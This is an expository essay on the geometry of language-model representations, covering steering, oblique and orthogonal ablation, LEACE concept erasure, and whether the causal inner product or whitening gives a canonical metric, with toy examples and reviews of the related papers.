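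3. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the output of each of these heads. Here θ is a direction of length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it.

For θ, Li and colleagues tried both the probe weights and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. They scored the model by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that it couldn't do well by declining to comment. The unedited model scored 30.5%. Random directions gave 31.2%, probe weights 34.8% and the difference of means 42.3%. They tuned α separately for each direction, so the probe's lower score is unlikely to be the result of too weak an edit.

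The two directions differ because a good probe corrects for correlations in the activations. If the activations for true and false answers have the same covariance matrix Σ and their means differ by δ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. These weights point along δ only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ.

Scaling by σ removes some of the dependence on coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that if B rotates the activations and multiplies them by s, then σ is also multiplied by s, so σθ transforms as a displacement should. But a head's output is an average of value vectors, and the architecture allows any invertible change of coordinates there. If the change stretches some directions more than others, normalised probe weights point in the wrong direction. The difference of means, δ, keeps the right direction, but its length is wrong after normalising and scaling by σ. Retuning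 α would fix the length for a single head, but when 48 heads share one α, the balance between them changes. Adding αδ without normalising δ would avoid the problem.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the difference of means, δ. The research group EleutherAI considers a model whose later layers read a concept through an unknown linear function β·h + c. If this function predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does, then β·δ > 0. If β·δ were zero or negative, the function's average output would be no higher for texts with the concept than for texts without it, and under the usual convex losses such a predictor can't beat a constant.

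Adding δ therefore always moves the reading the right way. For any direction that isn't a positive multiple of δ, the reading from some function that predicts the labels would stay the same or fall. EleutherAI states the optimality result for vectors of length 1, but this version needs only pairings.

### Projecting a direction out

To remove a concept by moving activations along v, a researcher needs a reading vector w to decide how far to move each one. The edit is h − cv, with c chosen so that the reading w·(h − cv) is zero. This gives c = (w·h)/(w·v), provided that w·v isn't zero, and so the edit multiplies h by

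P = I − vwᵀ/(wᵀv).

If v becomes Bv and w becomes B⁻ᵀw, then wᵀv is unchanged and P becomes

I − Bv(wᵀB⁻¹)/(wᵀv) = BPB⁻¹.

Since (BPB⁻¹)(Bh) = B(Ph), the edit carries over. It needs no metric as long as the researcher supplies v and w separately.

P is called an oblique projection because v need not be perpendicular to the plane of vectors with w·h = 0. Ordinary directional ablation sets w = v, which makes the projection orthogonal. The researcher then chooses only v, and w follows from the Euclidean metric. Any other metric M would give w = Mv and usually a different edit.

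The table applies each recipe to the toy context whose log-odds are 2 for female and 1 for French.

| Edit | Log-odds (female, French), original | Log-odds (female, French), sheared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Add the difference of means | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Add the probe weights | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Project out French, with v and w given separately | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Project out French orthogonally, with w = v | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

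In the last row, ablating "French" in the sheared model makes French words *more* likely. The orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, but in the sheared model that coordinate measures French minus female.

In a residual stream with RMSNorm and its gains folded in, the only changes of basis the architecture allows are rotations and reflections, so orthogonal ablation carries over between equivalent settings of the weights. The result is therefore reproducible across those settings, but this isn't evidence that the model reads the concept with w = v.

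Yao and colleagues point to a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues (2024), which used the same difference of means for both addition and ablation. Adding the vector uses its length, whereas ablating it uses only its direction but requires a metric, which addition doesn't. Both edits worked, and Arditi and colleagues took the two results together as evidence for a single refusal direction.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

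*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that, after an edit, no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess exactly when the average edited activation is the same for every class. For a yes-or-no concept whose class means differ by δ, an affine edit that maps an activation h to Ph + b therefore prevents such prediction if and only if Pδ = 0.

This condition needs no metric, but many edits satisfy it, including one that replaces every activation with zero. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the edit that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared length of the change. Length requires a metric M, so one would expect a different answer for each M. Instead, a single edit is best for all of them. If the activations have mean m and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the edit for a yes-or-no concept is

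h − δ · w·(h − m)/(w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

This is the general projection, applied after subtracting the mean. It moves activations along the difference of means δ, and w is proportional to the weights of a least-squares probe. Under a change of coordinates B, the covariance Σ becomes BΣBᵀ and δ becomes Bδ, so w becomes B⁻ᵀw and the edit is the same operation in the new coordinates.

A short calculation shows why M drops out. Take activations with mean zero and write the edit as h − Rh, so that erasing the concept requires Rδ = δ. The edit above has R* = δwᵀ/(wᵀδ). Any other erasing edit has R = R* + D with Dδ = 0. Because wᵀΣ = δᵀ, the vectors R*h and Dh are uncorrelated:

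average of (R*h)(Dh)ᵀ = R*ΣDᵀ = δ(Dδ)ᵀ/(wᵀδ) = 0.

Under any metric, the average squared length of Rh is therefore that of R*h plus that of Dh, so D can never reduce the total.

For example, suppose the toy model has four equally common contexts, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), and only (1, 2) comes from a poem. The difference of means is a multiple of (1, 2), and w is a multiple of (−1, 2). LEACE sends (1, 2) and (−1, −2) to zero and leaves the other two contexts unchanged. The table compares LEACE with the orthogonal projections in the two models by the sum of squared changes over the four contexts.

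| Edit that erases "poem" | Total change, original metric | Total change, sheared metric |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal in the original model | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| Orthogonal in the sheared model | 12.5 | 5 |
| LEACE | 10 | 4 |

An orthogonal projection isn't the smallest change that erases a concept, even under its own metric. It finds the nearest point in a fixed plane, but erasing a concept fixes only the direction that goes to zero and leaves the choice of plane free.

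The choice of projection also affects experimental conclusions. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B. LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal method that erases the same kind of information raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 achieved by guessing from token frequencies alone. A researcher who used only the orthogonal method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. (That method also lacks the correction for the mean, so the projection may not account for the whole gap.)

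*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary ablation of the difference of means is the same edit as LEACE if the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The formula for w shows that a weaker condition on the covariance is enough, namely that Σ doesn't change the direction of δ. *MidSteer* also studies an edit that subtracts twice as much, which reverses a concept instead of erasing it. The calculation above also applies here, with Rδ = 2δ, so the least disruptive reversal is the same under every metric too.

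### What is left to choose?

The theorem is that, among affine edits that remove all linear information about a concept, a single edit minimises the average squared change under every inner product. It is the only minimiser if the activations vary in every direction and the metric gives every nonzero vector a positive length. If the activations don't vary along some direction, the edit can do anything to that direction without affecting the average. Belrose and colleagues also allow "metrics" that give some directions zero length, and changes along those directions don't affect the average either.

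The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a metric for measuring disruption, but still has to choose the texts that determine Σ. LEACE is the orthogonal projection for the metric Σ⁻¹, so the metric comes from the data, and a different sample of texts would generally give a different edit.

The theorem also assumes that one metric applies to all texts. Belrose and colleagues suggest that an inner product can approximate other measures of disruption, such as the KL divergence between predictions. But the best such approximation usually varies from one activation to another, which the theorem doesn't allow. The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear information, which a later layer might still use.

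A small average change may also be the wrong goal. Someone who removes gender from a system that screens CVs may care more about keeping information about professions, which correlate with gender. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, also require the activations to keep their covariance with a second label, such as profession. The best edit is then usually a different oblique projection, which again doesn't depend on M.

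They prove that the choice between such projections makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained afterwards without regularisation, because an invertible linear map relates the projected activations. The choice does matter for a language model whose later layers stay frozen, since those layers were trained on the original activations.

Erasure is simpler if the concept's label is known for each text while the model runs. For a yes-or-no concept, EleutherAI derives an edit that moves every activation along δ until both classes have the same mean. This edit uses the label instead of the reading vector, so it doesn't need Σ.

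### Many vectors can steer the same way

Even in a single model with fixed coordinates, steering doesn't single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation

logits after steering ≈ logits before + αJv,

where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have the same effect to first order. This argument needs no metric.

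They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait they computed a difference-of-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, then compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, the averages for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten averages were above 0.2.

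These results don't show that Ju = 0 for the added vectors u. A random vector almost never satisfies this equation exactly, and Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of directions that have no effect from the covariance of the activations, not from J. In the last layer, the diversity condition implies that every nonzero displacement changes the log-odds of some pair of tokens.

A simpler explanation is that the experiment measures only one score per trait. If g is the gradient of that score, adding αv changes the score by about αg·v, so any vector with the same value of g·v has about the same effect on it. Fixing that value leaves 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions free. For a random unit vector v, g·v is typically only about 1/64 of g's length, so adding one would seldom change the score much even if the later layers ignored nothing. Two vectors that change formality equally could still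 have different side effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the magnitude of d never exceeded about 0.25. They take this as evidence that very different vectors are equivalent. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing a steering vector should roughly reverse its effect. The component and its reverse can't both have the same effect as the difference of means unless all three vectors have little effect. A small d between two steered outputs could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

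### What does a successful edit show?

If adding v makes a model's answers more formal, then v has a positive pairing with the gradient of formality, at least on average over the texts tested. This is a fact about the model's behaviour, and it holds in every equivalent model once v is transformed to match. But v isn't the unique direction for formality, because a hyperplane of other vectors has the same pairing with the gradient.

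A successful edit is also weak evidence about where a model stores a concept. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the truthfulness experiment on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. With Li and colleagues' method, editing 16 heads chosen by probe accuracy worked much better than editing 16 random heads. But when they trained the edits directly to favour truthful answers, random heads often did just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing the single head worked as well as fine-tuning the model's attention output matrices in every layer, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

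A researcher can narrow down the direction by specifying more of the edit's effects. If the diversity condition holds, the changes in log-odds for d suitably chosen pairs of tokens determine the displacement in the last layer. In the toy model, only one displacement raises the log-odds for French by 1 and leaves those for female unchanged. It is (0, 1) in the original coordinates, and the shear maps it to the only displacement with these effects in the sheared model.

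## Is the causal inner product found in the model or chosen by the analyst?

Pairing a change in the context vector with a difference between token vectors needs no metric, but comparing two token differences does. Training doesn't supply one, so Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Anyone can compute it from a model's token vectors, and it has the same values in every linearly equivalent model, but so do infinitely many other metrics. The rule that picks this one includes choices that neither the model's predictions nor Park and colleagues' premises settle.

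### From separable concepts to a formula

The derivation has four premises:

1. Every concept W has a direction γ_W in the token space, because pairs of words that differ only in W have parallel arrows.
2. The metric M makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, so γ_W·(Mγ_Z) = 0 if W and Z are separable.
3. There are d mutually separable concepts whose arrows form a basis of the d-dimensional space.
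4. If one picks a token vector γ uniformly at random from the vocabulary, the readings λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent for separable concepts. (This is Assumption 3.3 in the paper. As before, λ_W is the context step that changes W alone.)

Park and colleagues impose the second premise as a requirement on the metric; they did not observe it in a model. The step λ_W and the vector Mγ_W both have a zero pairing with the arrow of every concept separable from W. If those arrows and γ_W form a basis, only one direction has these zero pairings and a positive pairing with γ_W, so Mγ_W must point along λ_W. The right angles are then equivalent to the behavioural requirement that M turn each concept's token arrow into the context step that changes only that concept.

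The third premise is a strong assumption. For LLaMA-2 7B, it requires 4,096 mutually separable concepts, and a 4,096-dimensional space can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more separable concepts than it has dimensions, as superposition suggests, no metric can make them all exactly perpendicular.

Park and colleagues motivate the fourth premise with the example that learning a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They apply this to the vocabulary, not to running text, where French passages might happen to be mostly about men. Their proof requires only zero correlation.

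The formula (Theorem 3.4) then takes a few lines. Scale each of the d concept arrows to length 1 under M and make them the columns of a matrix C. Since they are perpendicular, CᵀMC = I, and therefore MC = C⁻ᵀ. The columns of MC are the context steps, so if Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, the fourth premise makes

(MC)ᵀΣ(MC) = C⁻¹ΣC⁻ᵀ

a diagonal matrix. Calling it D⁻¹ and inverting both sides gives CᵀΣ⁻¹C = D. Park and colleagues set D = I, which gives M = Σ⁻¹. This is the metric that whitens the token vectors, and statisticians know it as the Mahalanobis metric. No concept appears in it, so its connection to meaning depends entirely on the premises.

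### Does it survive a change of coordinates?

In an equivalent model, each token vector γ becomes Aγ + β. The shift β doesn't affect the covariance, which becomes AΣAᵀ. Two arrows u and v become Au and Av, so their new inner product is

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The metric changes along with the coordinates, and every length and angle stays the same. The toy pair confirms this:

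| | Original | Sheared |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance Σ of the four words | [[0.25, 0], [0, 0.25]] | [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] |
| Metric Σ⁻¹ | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] | [[4, −4], [−4, 8]] |
| Gender arrow | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Language arrow | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Squared length of each arrow under Σ⁻¹ | 4 | 4 |
| Inner product of the two arrows under Σ⁻¹ | 0 | 0 |

The causal inner product therefore passes the invariance test that the Euclidean one fails, provided the diversity condition holds. Suppose the toy model had a third dimension in which every context vector is 0. Moving "reine" from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) would then change no prediction, but it would raise the cosine between the gender and language arrows under Σ⁻¹ from 0, its value in the original plane, to 0.5.

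### What do the premises leave open?

A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. Making d axes mutually perpendicular fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, which leaves the d diagonal entries of D free, or 4,096 numbers for LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these entries. The premises do not require D = I, but it gives a convenient unit, in which a length of 1 along any concept axis equals one standard deviation of the vocabulary along that axis.

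For example, let the gender arrow be e₁ = (1, 0) and the language arrow be e₂ = (0, 1). They are perpendicular under both the metric I and the metric diag(1, 9). But the cosine between e₁ and (1, 1), the arrow from "king" to "reine", is 0.71 under the first metric and 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 under the second.

Whatever D is, the d concepts stay perpendicular and Mγ_W points along the same context step. But D does affect any direction that combines several axes. Concepts that are not separable from each other, such as English to French and French to German, generally have such directions. The premises therefore determine which inner products are zero, but not the sizes of the others.

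Requiring more pairs of directions to be perpendicular could remove some of this freedom. If (1, 1) and (1, −1) also had to be perpendicular in the toy model, a metric diag(s₁, s₂) would need s₁ = s₂, which leaves only the overall scale free. Park and colleagues don't have enough of these requirements to do this for a real model.

The fourth premise doesn't help either, because it is a claim about the vocabulary. It guarantees that Σ⁻¹ is one of the metrics the other premises allow, so a researcher can compute such a metric without first finding thousands of concepts.

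That guarantee depends on the vocabulary and on how the analyst samples from it. The table shows the cosine between the toy model's gender and language arrows under Σ⁻¹ for three vocabularies. The odds among the words the vocabularies share are the same in all three.

| Vocabulary | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| The four words | 0 | 90° |
| The four words and two more tokens at (1, 1) | −0.25 | 104° |
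| "king", "queen" and "roi" only | 0.5 | 60° |

The two extra tokens could be variant spellings of "reine". They make the female and French readings correlated across the vocabulary, so the fourth premise no longer holds. Counting "reine" three times in the original vocabulary would have the same effect.

Real vocabularies contain many such accidents. In LLaMA-2, "princess" is split into "prin" and "cess", and the token for the French word "bas" also begins "basalt" and "basil". Uniform sampling gives every fragment the same weight as a common word. The invariance proof holds for any fixed set of weights, including weights based on word frequency, so it is not a reason to prefer uniform ones.

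### The evidence from LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their metric on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of analogies, such as verb to past tense or male to female. Four were pairs of languages, and one went from frequent to infrequent words. They estimated each concept's vector by averaging over 4 to 63 word pairs. They ran four main experiments with these vectors.

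They first checked whether each concept has a consistent direction. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the pair onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs aligned with this direction much more than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

They then drew a heatmap of the inner products between all 27 arrows. Most were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks of related concepts, with ten verb concepts in one block and the four language pairs in another. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all its nouns.

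The causal inner product also gives better results in the cases where the Euclidean cosines were wrong. The frequency direction overlaps much less with other concepts, and English to French now overlaps with French to German and French to Spanish but hardly at all with German to Spanish. The metric gave sensible results for Gemma-2B too.

The third experiment used the arrows as probes. The French-to-Spanish arrow separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male-to-female arrow did not.

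Finally, they steered the model on 15 contexts in which the next word should be "king", by adding αΣ⁻¹γ_W to its final-layer context vectors. Steering towards "female" raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but left those of "King" against "king" unchanged. After "Long live the", the most likely word changed from "king" to "Queen" at α = 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2, and by 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at the highest α was "woman".

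### How much of this evidence is independent?

The steering experiment looks like a test of the heatmap by other means, but most of it follows from the heatmap by algebra. Adding αMγ_W to a context vector changes the log-odds of a token y₁ against y₀ by

(αMγ_W)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) = α γ_WᵀM(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

The right side is α times the causal inner product of the concept's arrow with the arrow from y₀ to y₁. It doesn't contain the context vector, so the change is the same in all 15 contexts, and one could calculate it from the token vectors without giving the model any text.

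In the toy model, the gender arrow is (0.5, 0) when scaled to length 1 under Σ⁻¹, and the corresponding context step is (2, 0). Adding this step raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 in every context, which equals the inner product of (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) under Σ⁻¹.

Steering towards "female" therefore repeats the projection test for the pair "king" and "queen". For "king" and "King", it repeats the heatmap's entry for gender and capitalisation, but with one word pair instead of an average. The lists of likely words add a little more, because they depend on the context and every other token.

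The same problem affects a check of the fourth premise. Park and colleagues plotted the readings of all 32,000 tokens for gender and for English to French, and found no correlation. For two related verb concepts, the readings were correlated. But they had computed the context steps from the formula, as Σ⁻¹γ_W and Σ⁻¹γ_Z. The covariance between the readings is then

(Σ⁻¹γ_W)ᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹γ_Z) = γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z,

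which is the heatmap entry for the same two concepts.

The probe experiment is independent, but it doesn't test the metric. A probe reading is the pairing γ_W·λ(x), which doesn't involve M, so the probe would separate French from Spanish equally well whatever M was. The experiment supports the first premise, that concepts have directions, and does so for every equivalent model. The evidence for the metric is therefore mainly the pattern in the heatmap.

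### Does whitening make everything perpendicular?

Golechha and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this pattern is mostly "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces. An earlier version of their argument, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, describes the word lists they used as controls. One has six emotions, with words such as "mirth" and "bliss" under joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" under sadness. The other has five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated words each, the first of which begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The near-right angles mentioned earlier, between opposites and between nonsense categories, came from these lists.

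Whitening guarantees part of this result. Let u be any direction of length 1 under Σ⁻¹, and let the token vectors be centered on their mean. Averaged over the vocabulary, the squared inner product of u with a token vector is exactly 1, and the squared length of a token vector is exactly d. The average squared cosine between u and the tokens, weighted by the tokens' squared lengths, is therefore 1/d, the same as for random directions. For Gemma-2B, where d is 2,048, this gives a typical cosine of 0.022. This average is the same whether or not the model has been trained.

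If the vocabulary has only d + 1 tokens, and they don't all lie in a lower-dimensional plane, Σ⁻¹ makes every two of them equally far apart. Two arrows that share a starting point then always meet at 60 degrees, as in the three-word vocabulary, and two arrows with no token in common are always perpendicular. The metric is still invariant, but whitening has removed all the information that could distinguish one such model from another.

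LLaMA-2 has about eight tokens per dimension and Gemma-2B about 125, so their whitened vectors can differ from those of other models. The verb concepts show that some concept directions lie close together. But we should expect two arbitrary directions to be nearly perpendicular, so the many zeros in the heatmap are weak evidence that the metric detects separability. The blocks of related concepts are better evidence that the token vectors reflect meaning, although the sizes of those entries depend on D.

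The improvement over the Euclidean metric may also have a simpler explanation. Whitening shrinks the directions in which the vocabulary varies most. If word frequency is one of them, whitening would reduce its overlap with other concepts even if the premises about separability were false.

### Hierarchies and better controls

The debate sharpened over an extension of the theory to attributes such as "is an animal", which have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) assign a vector to each such attribute. After whitening, the ideal vector ℓ for animals gives the same positive reading for every animal word and 0 for every other word. If ℓ gave "dog" a higher reading than "cat", adding ℓ to a context would also change the odds between the two. Park and colleagues don't expect real training to produce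 these ideal vectors exactly.

Making a text more likely to be about animals should not change the odds that it is about mammals rather than birds. The animal vector should therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It should also be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. The metric now has to satisfy these conditions for subordinate concepts, as well as make separable concepts perpendicular.

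They tested the prediction on Gemma-2B using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words into a hierarchy. In almost all cases, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* appeared to find the same relation between sadness and joy. Park, the first author of both papers on the causal inner product, replied that the critics' plot didn't use a vector for joy at all. With one estimated from their own word list, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, about ten times the random level. The cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, so the hierarchical relation did not hold. Park also agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and the revised paper added several:

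| Vectors | Parent against child minus parent, all words | The same, with a separate 70% sample of words for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Randomly chosen parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Word vectors shuffled among words | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The random-parent baseline answers the simplest form of the objection. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, they would be nearly perpendicular, and for vectors of equal length the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference would be about −0.71, not 0.

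The shuffled baseline is harder to beat. Shuffling destroys the meaning of the categories but keeps every child's words among its parent's words, and Park and colleagues explain why that alone produces the right angle. Suppose the child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular to each other, with squared length L, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The parent's inner product with the child is 3L/(3 × 6) = L/6, and its inner product with itself is 6L/36 = L/6. Because these are equal, the parent's vector is perpendicular to the child's vector minus the parent's.

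This arithmetic no longer holds when each category gets a separate sample of words. If the parent has N words, the average inner product of parent and child stays at L/N, but the parent's squared length rises to L/(0.7N) because the parent vector averages fewer words. The cosine should then be about −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.19 if it has a third. These values agree with the roughly −0.2 found for the shuffled vectors. The cosine for the original vectors stayed near 0, so words in real categories must have something in common that shuffled words lack.

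A test that doesn't depend on right angles leads to the same conclusion. For most categories, a vector fitted to 70% of the words produced readings close to the expected value for the remaining words and near 0 for random words. After shuffling, the readings for the remaining words were also near 0.

These controls show that the token vectors encode the hierarchy, but not that Σ⁻¹ is the right metric for measuring it. Park and colleagues repeated the right-angle test without whitening, and the cosines were no longer close to 0. But that comparison used all the words, and in that setting even shuffled vectors pass the test once they are whitened. To show that the metric matters for meaning, they would need to compare the two metrics on the separate samples.

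A steering experiment in the same paper shows how approximate the separation is. Adding a plant-to-animal step of length 1 raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.13. The log-odds of mammals against reptiles changed by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs. For random pairs of tokens, the standard deviation of the change after whitening is √2, about 1.41. The step therefore changed the odds for individual mammal–reptile pairs almost as much as for arbitrary pairs. The average of 5.13 may also overstate the effect on new words, because the experiment tested the vectors on the same words used to fit them. Park and colleagues note in the table's caption that these changes are inner products and don't depend on the context.

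Golechha and colleagues also objected to the claim that the members of a category form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. Here they are clearly right that the shape alone means little, because any three points not on a line form a triangle and any four not in a plane form a tetrahedron. Park replied that the theory's contribution is to give the vectors lengths, so each category's words should gather at a corner. In practice, the words are somewhat scattered.

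### Could word statistics produce the same geometry?

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the near-right angles without any principle about separable concepts. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, in effect builds them from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of co-occurrence statistics.

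If co-occurrence depends only on distance in a symmetric tree, these eigenvectors follow the tree's branches. One gives plants and animals opposite signs, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The bird-fish eigenvector has opposite signs for birds and fish and zeros for plants, so it is perpendicular to the plant-animal eigenvector, which gives birds and fish the same sign. Broad distinctions are therefore perpendicular to the finer ones within them.

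Nava and Wyart confirm the pattern in word2vec and report that it extends to Gemma-2B's token vectors. The theory assumes an idealised tree and ignores noise, so it predicts only approximate right angles in real data. If the theory is correct, training does produce the hierarchical geometry, but that geometry isn't evidence that the model keeps concepts separate so that it can change one without changing the others.

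### Languages and lattices

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most directions for language pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular to each other. Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening alone can produce this, so they focus on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages.

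This is a better use of the metric, but some exceptions also result from how the vectors are constructed. The English-to-French and French-to-German difference vectors both involve French. If the average vectors for all eight languages were perpendicular and equally long, these two difference vectors would have a cosine of −0.5 even without any linguistic similarity. The 210 combinations of language pairs that share no language are therefore more informative than the 168 that share one.

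One of their clearest findings, that the arrow from Italian to Portuguese partly separates French texts from Spanish ones, doesn't depend on the metric. It comes from pairing a token arrow with context vectors, so it holds in every equivalent model. They also found that steering shifted the log-odds of the next token but gave only limited control over generated text. In the last layer, the shift follows from the inner products, so controlling generated text is the more demanding test.

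Marinov and colleagues also report that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a common Germanic direction. Any four points would form a tetrahedron, and the right angle needs to be tested against the same shuffled and separately sampled controls as the WordNet categories.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) cites the causal inner product to justify treating contexts and tokens as vectors in one space. In this theory, an attribute such as "can fly" is a direction with a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes pass their thresholds. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives a narrower concept, so the concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two have a closest common generalisation and specialisation.

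However, the experiments don't use the causal inner product. Xiong averaged the last hidden states over the tokens of each word or phrase and fitted a linear classifier for each attribute, without whitening by the token covariance. For animals, the classifiers reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83% on Gemma-7B, compared with 45% for random directions. Comparing a classifier's output with a threshold needs no metric, although the regularisation used in fitting depends on the coordinates. The result supports linear attributes but isn't evidence for or against Σ⁻¹.

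The causal inner product is also limited in scope. It comes from the softmax formula, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open problem. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that their method can't handle names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth", an example of a baseball player.

### A test that could fail

The semantic case for Σ⁻¹ depends on the claim that multiplying a concept's token arrow γ_W by Σ⁻¹ gives the context step that changes only that concept. So far, researchers have mostly computed the step from this formula. They could test the claim by measuring the step separately, subtracting the context vector for "He is the monarch of England" from the one for "She is the monarch of England", and checking whether the difference is parallel to Σ⁻¹γ_W.

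Switching to an equivalent model multiplies both vectors by A⁻ᵀ, so the test would give the same result for every equivalent model. Other token weights would give a different Σ and usually a different predicted direction, so the test could also show whether uniform sampling is a good choice. The test couldn't determine D, which changes the length of each concept's step but not its direction. Park and colleagues used the formula because it is hard to find pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

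## Do other proposed metrics have a better claim to be canonical?

The causal inner product is one of several metrics that researchers have proposed for comparing a model's vectors. A good case for calling one of them canonical would meet four criteria:

- *Invariance.* The metric gives the same lengths and angles in every equivalent model.
- *Uniqueness.* The argument for it leaves no other metric to choose.
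- *Independent support.* The argument doesn't assume the result that researchers hope to find, such as right angles between unrelated concepts.
- *Prediction.* The metric correctly predicts something that didn't go into it.

Invariance is the easiest criterion to meet, since any metric built from the covariance of the model's own vectors is invariant. The other three are harder. For example, the metric that makes all context vectors equally long can be both invariant and unique, but equal length has no obvious connection to meaning.

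### Whitening the activations

A common choice is to whiten the activations, which means using the inverse of their covariance matrix as the metric. Cain calls this a "canonical gauge", but also describes it as a choice that fixes the metric. Whitening doesn't fix the axes, because whitened vectors are still white after any rotation, so a claim about a single coordinate remains just as arbitrary.

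The metric also depends on which texts the researcher samples. Suppose the toy model's contexts are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), all equally common. Their covariance matrix is [[2.5, 2], [2, 2.5]], and under its inverse the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of −0.8. If the contexts are instead (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), the cosine is 0, even though the model is the same.

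Independent support for the whitening metric depends on the task. For erasing a concept, the LEACE theorem shows that this metric follows from the aim of changing the activations as little as possible. No such theorem shows that two texts are similar in meaning when their whitened vectors are close.

### Weighting words by frequency

The causal inner product instead whitens token vectors with every vocabulary entry weighted equally. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue in *Zipfian Whitening* that this misrepresents language. In large English corpora, "the" makes up about 5.9% of word occurrences and "isotropy" about 0.0000035%. A uniform sample from a vocabulary consists mostly of words that are rare in running text, such as "scintillation" and "rubato".

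Zipfian whitening is ordinary whitening except that it weights each word by its frequency when computing the mean and covariance. The name refers to Zipf's law, which describes how unequal word frequencies are. The weights can change angles considerably. If "king" accounts for 70% of the toy model's text and the other three words for 10% each, the cosine between the gender and language arrows is −0.375, compared with 0 for equal weights.

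Yokoi and colleagues tested the method on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence, then compared the similarity of each pair's averages with the human rating. A higher score means closer agreement with the human ratings.

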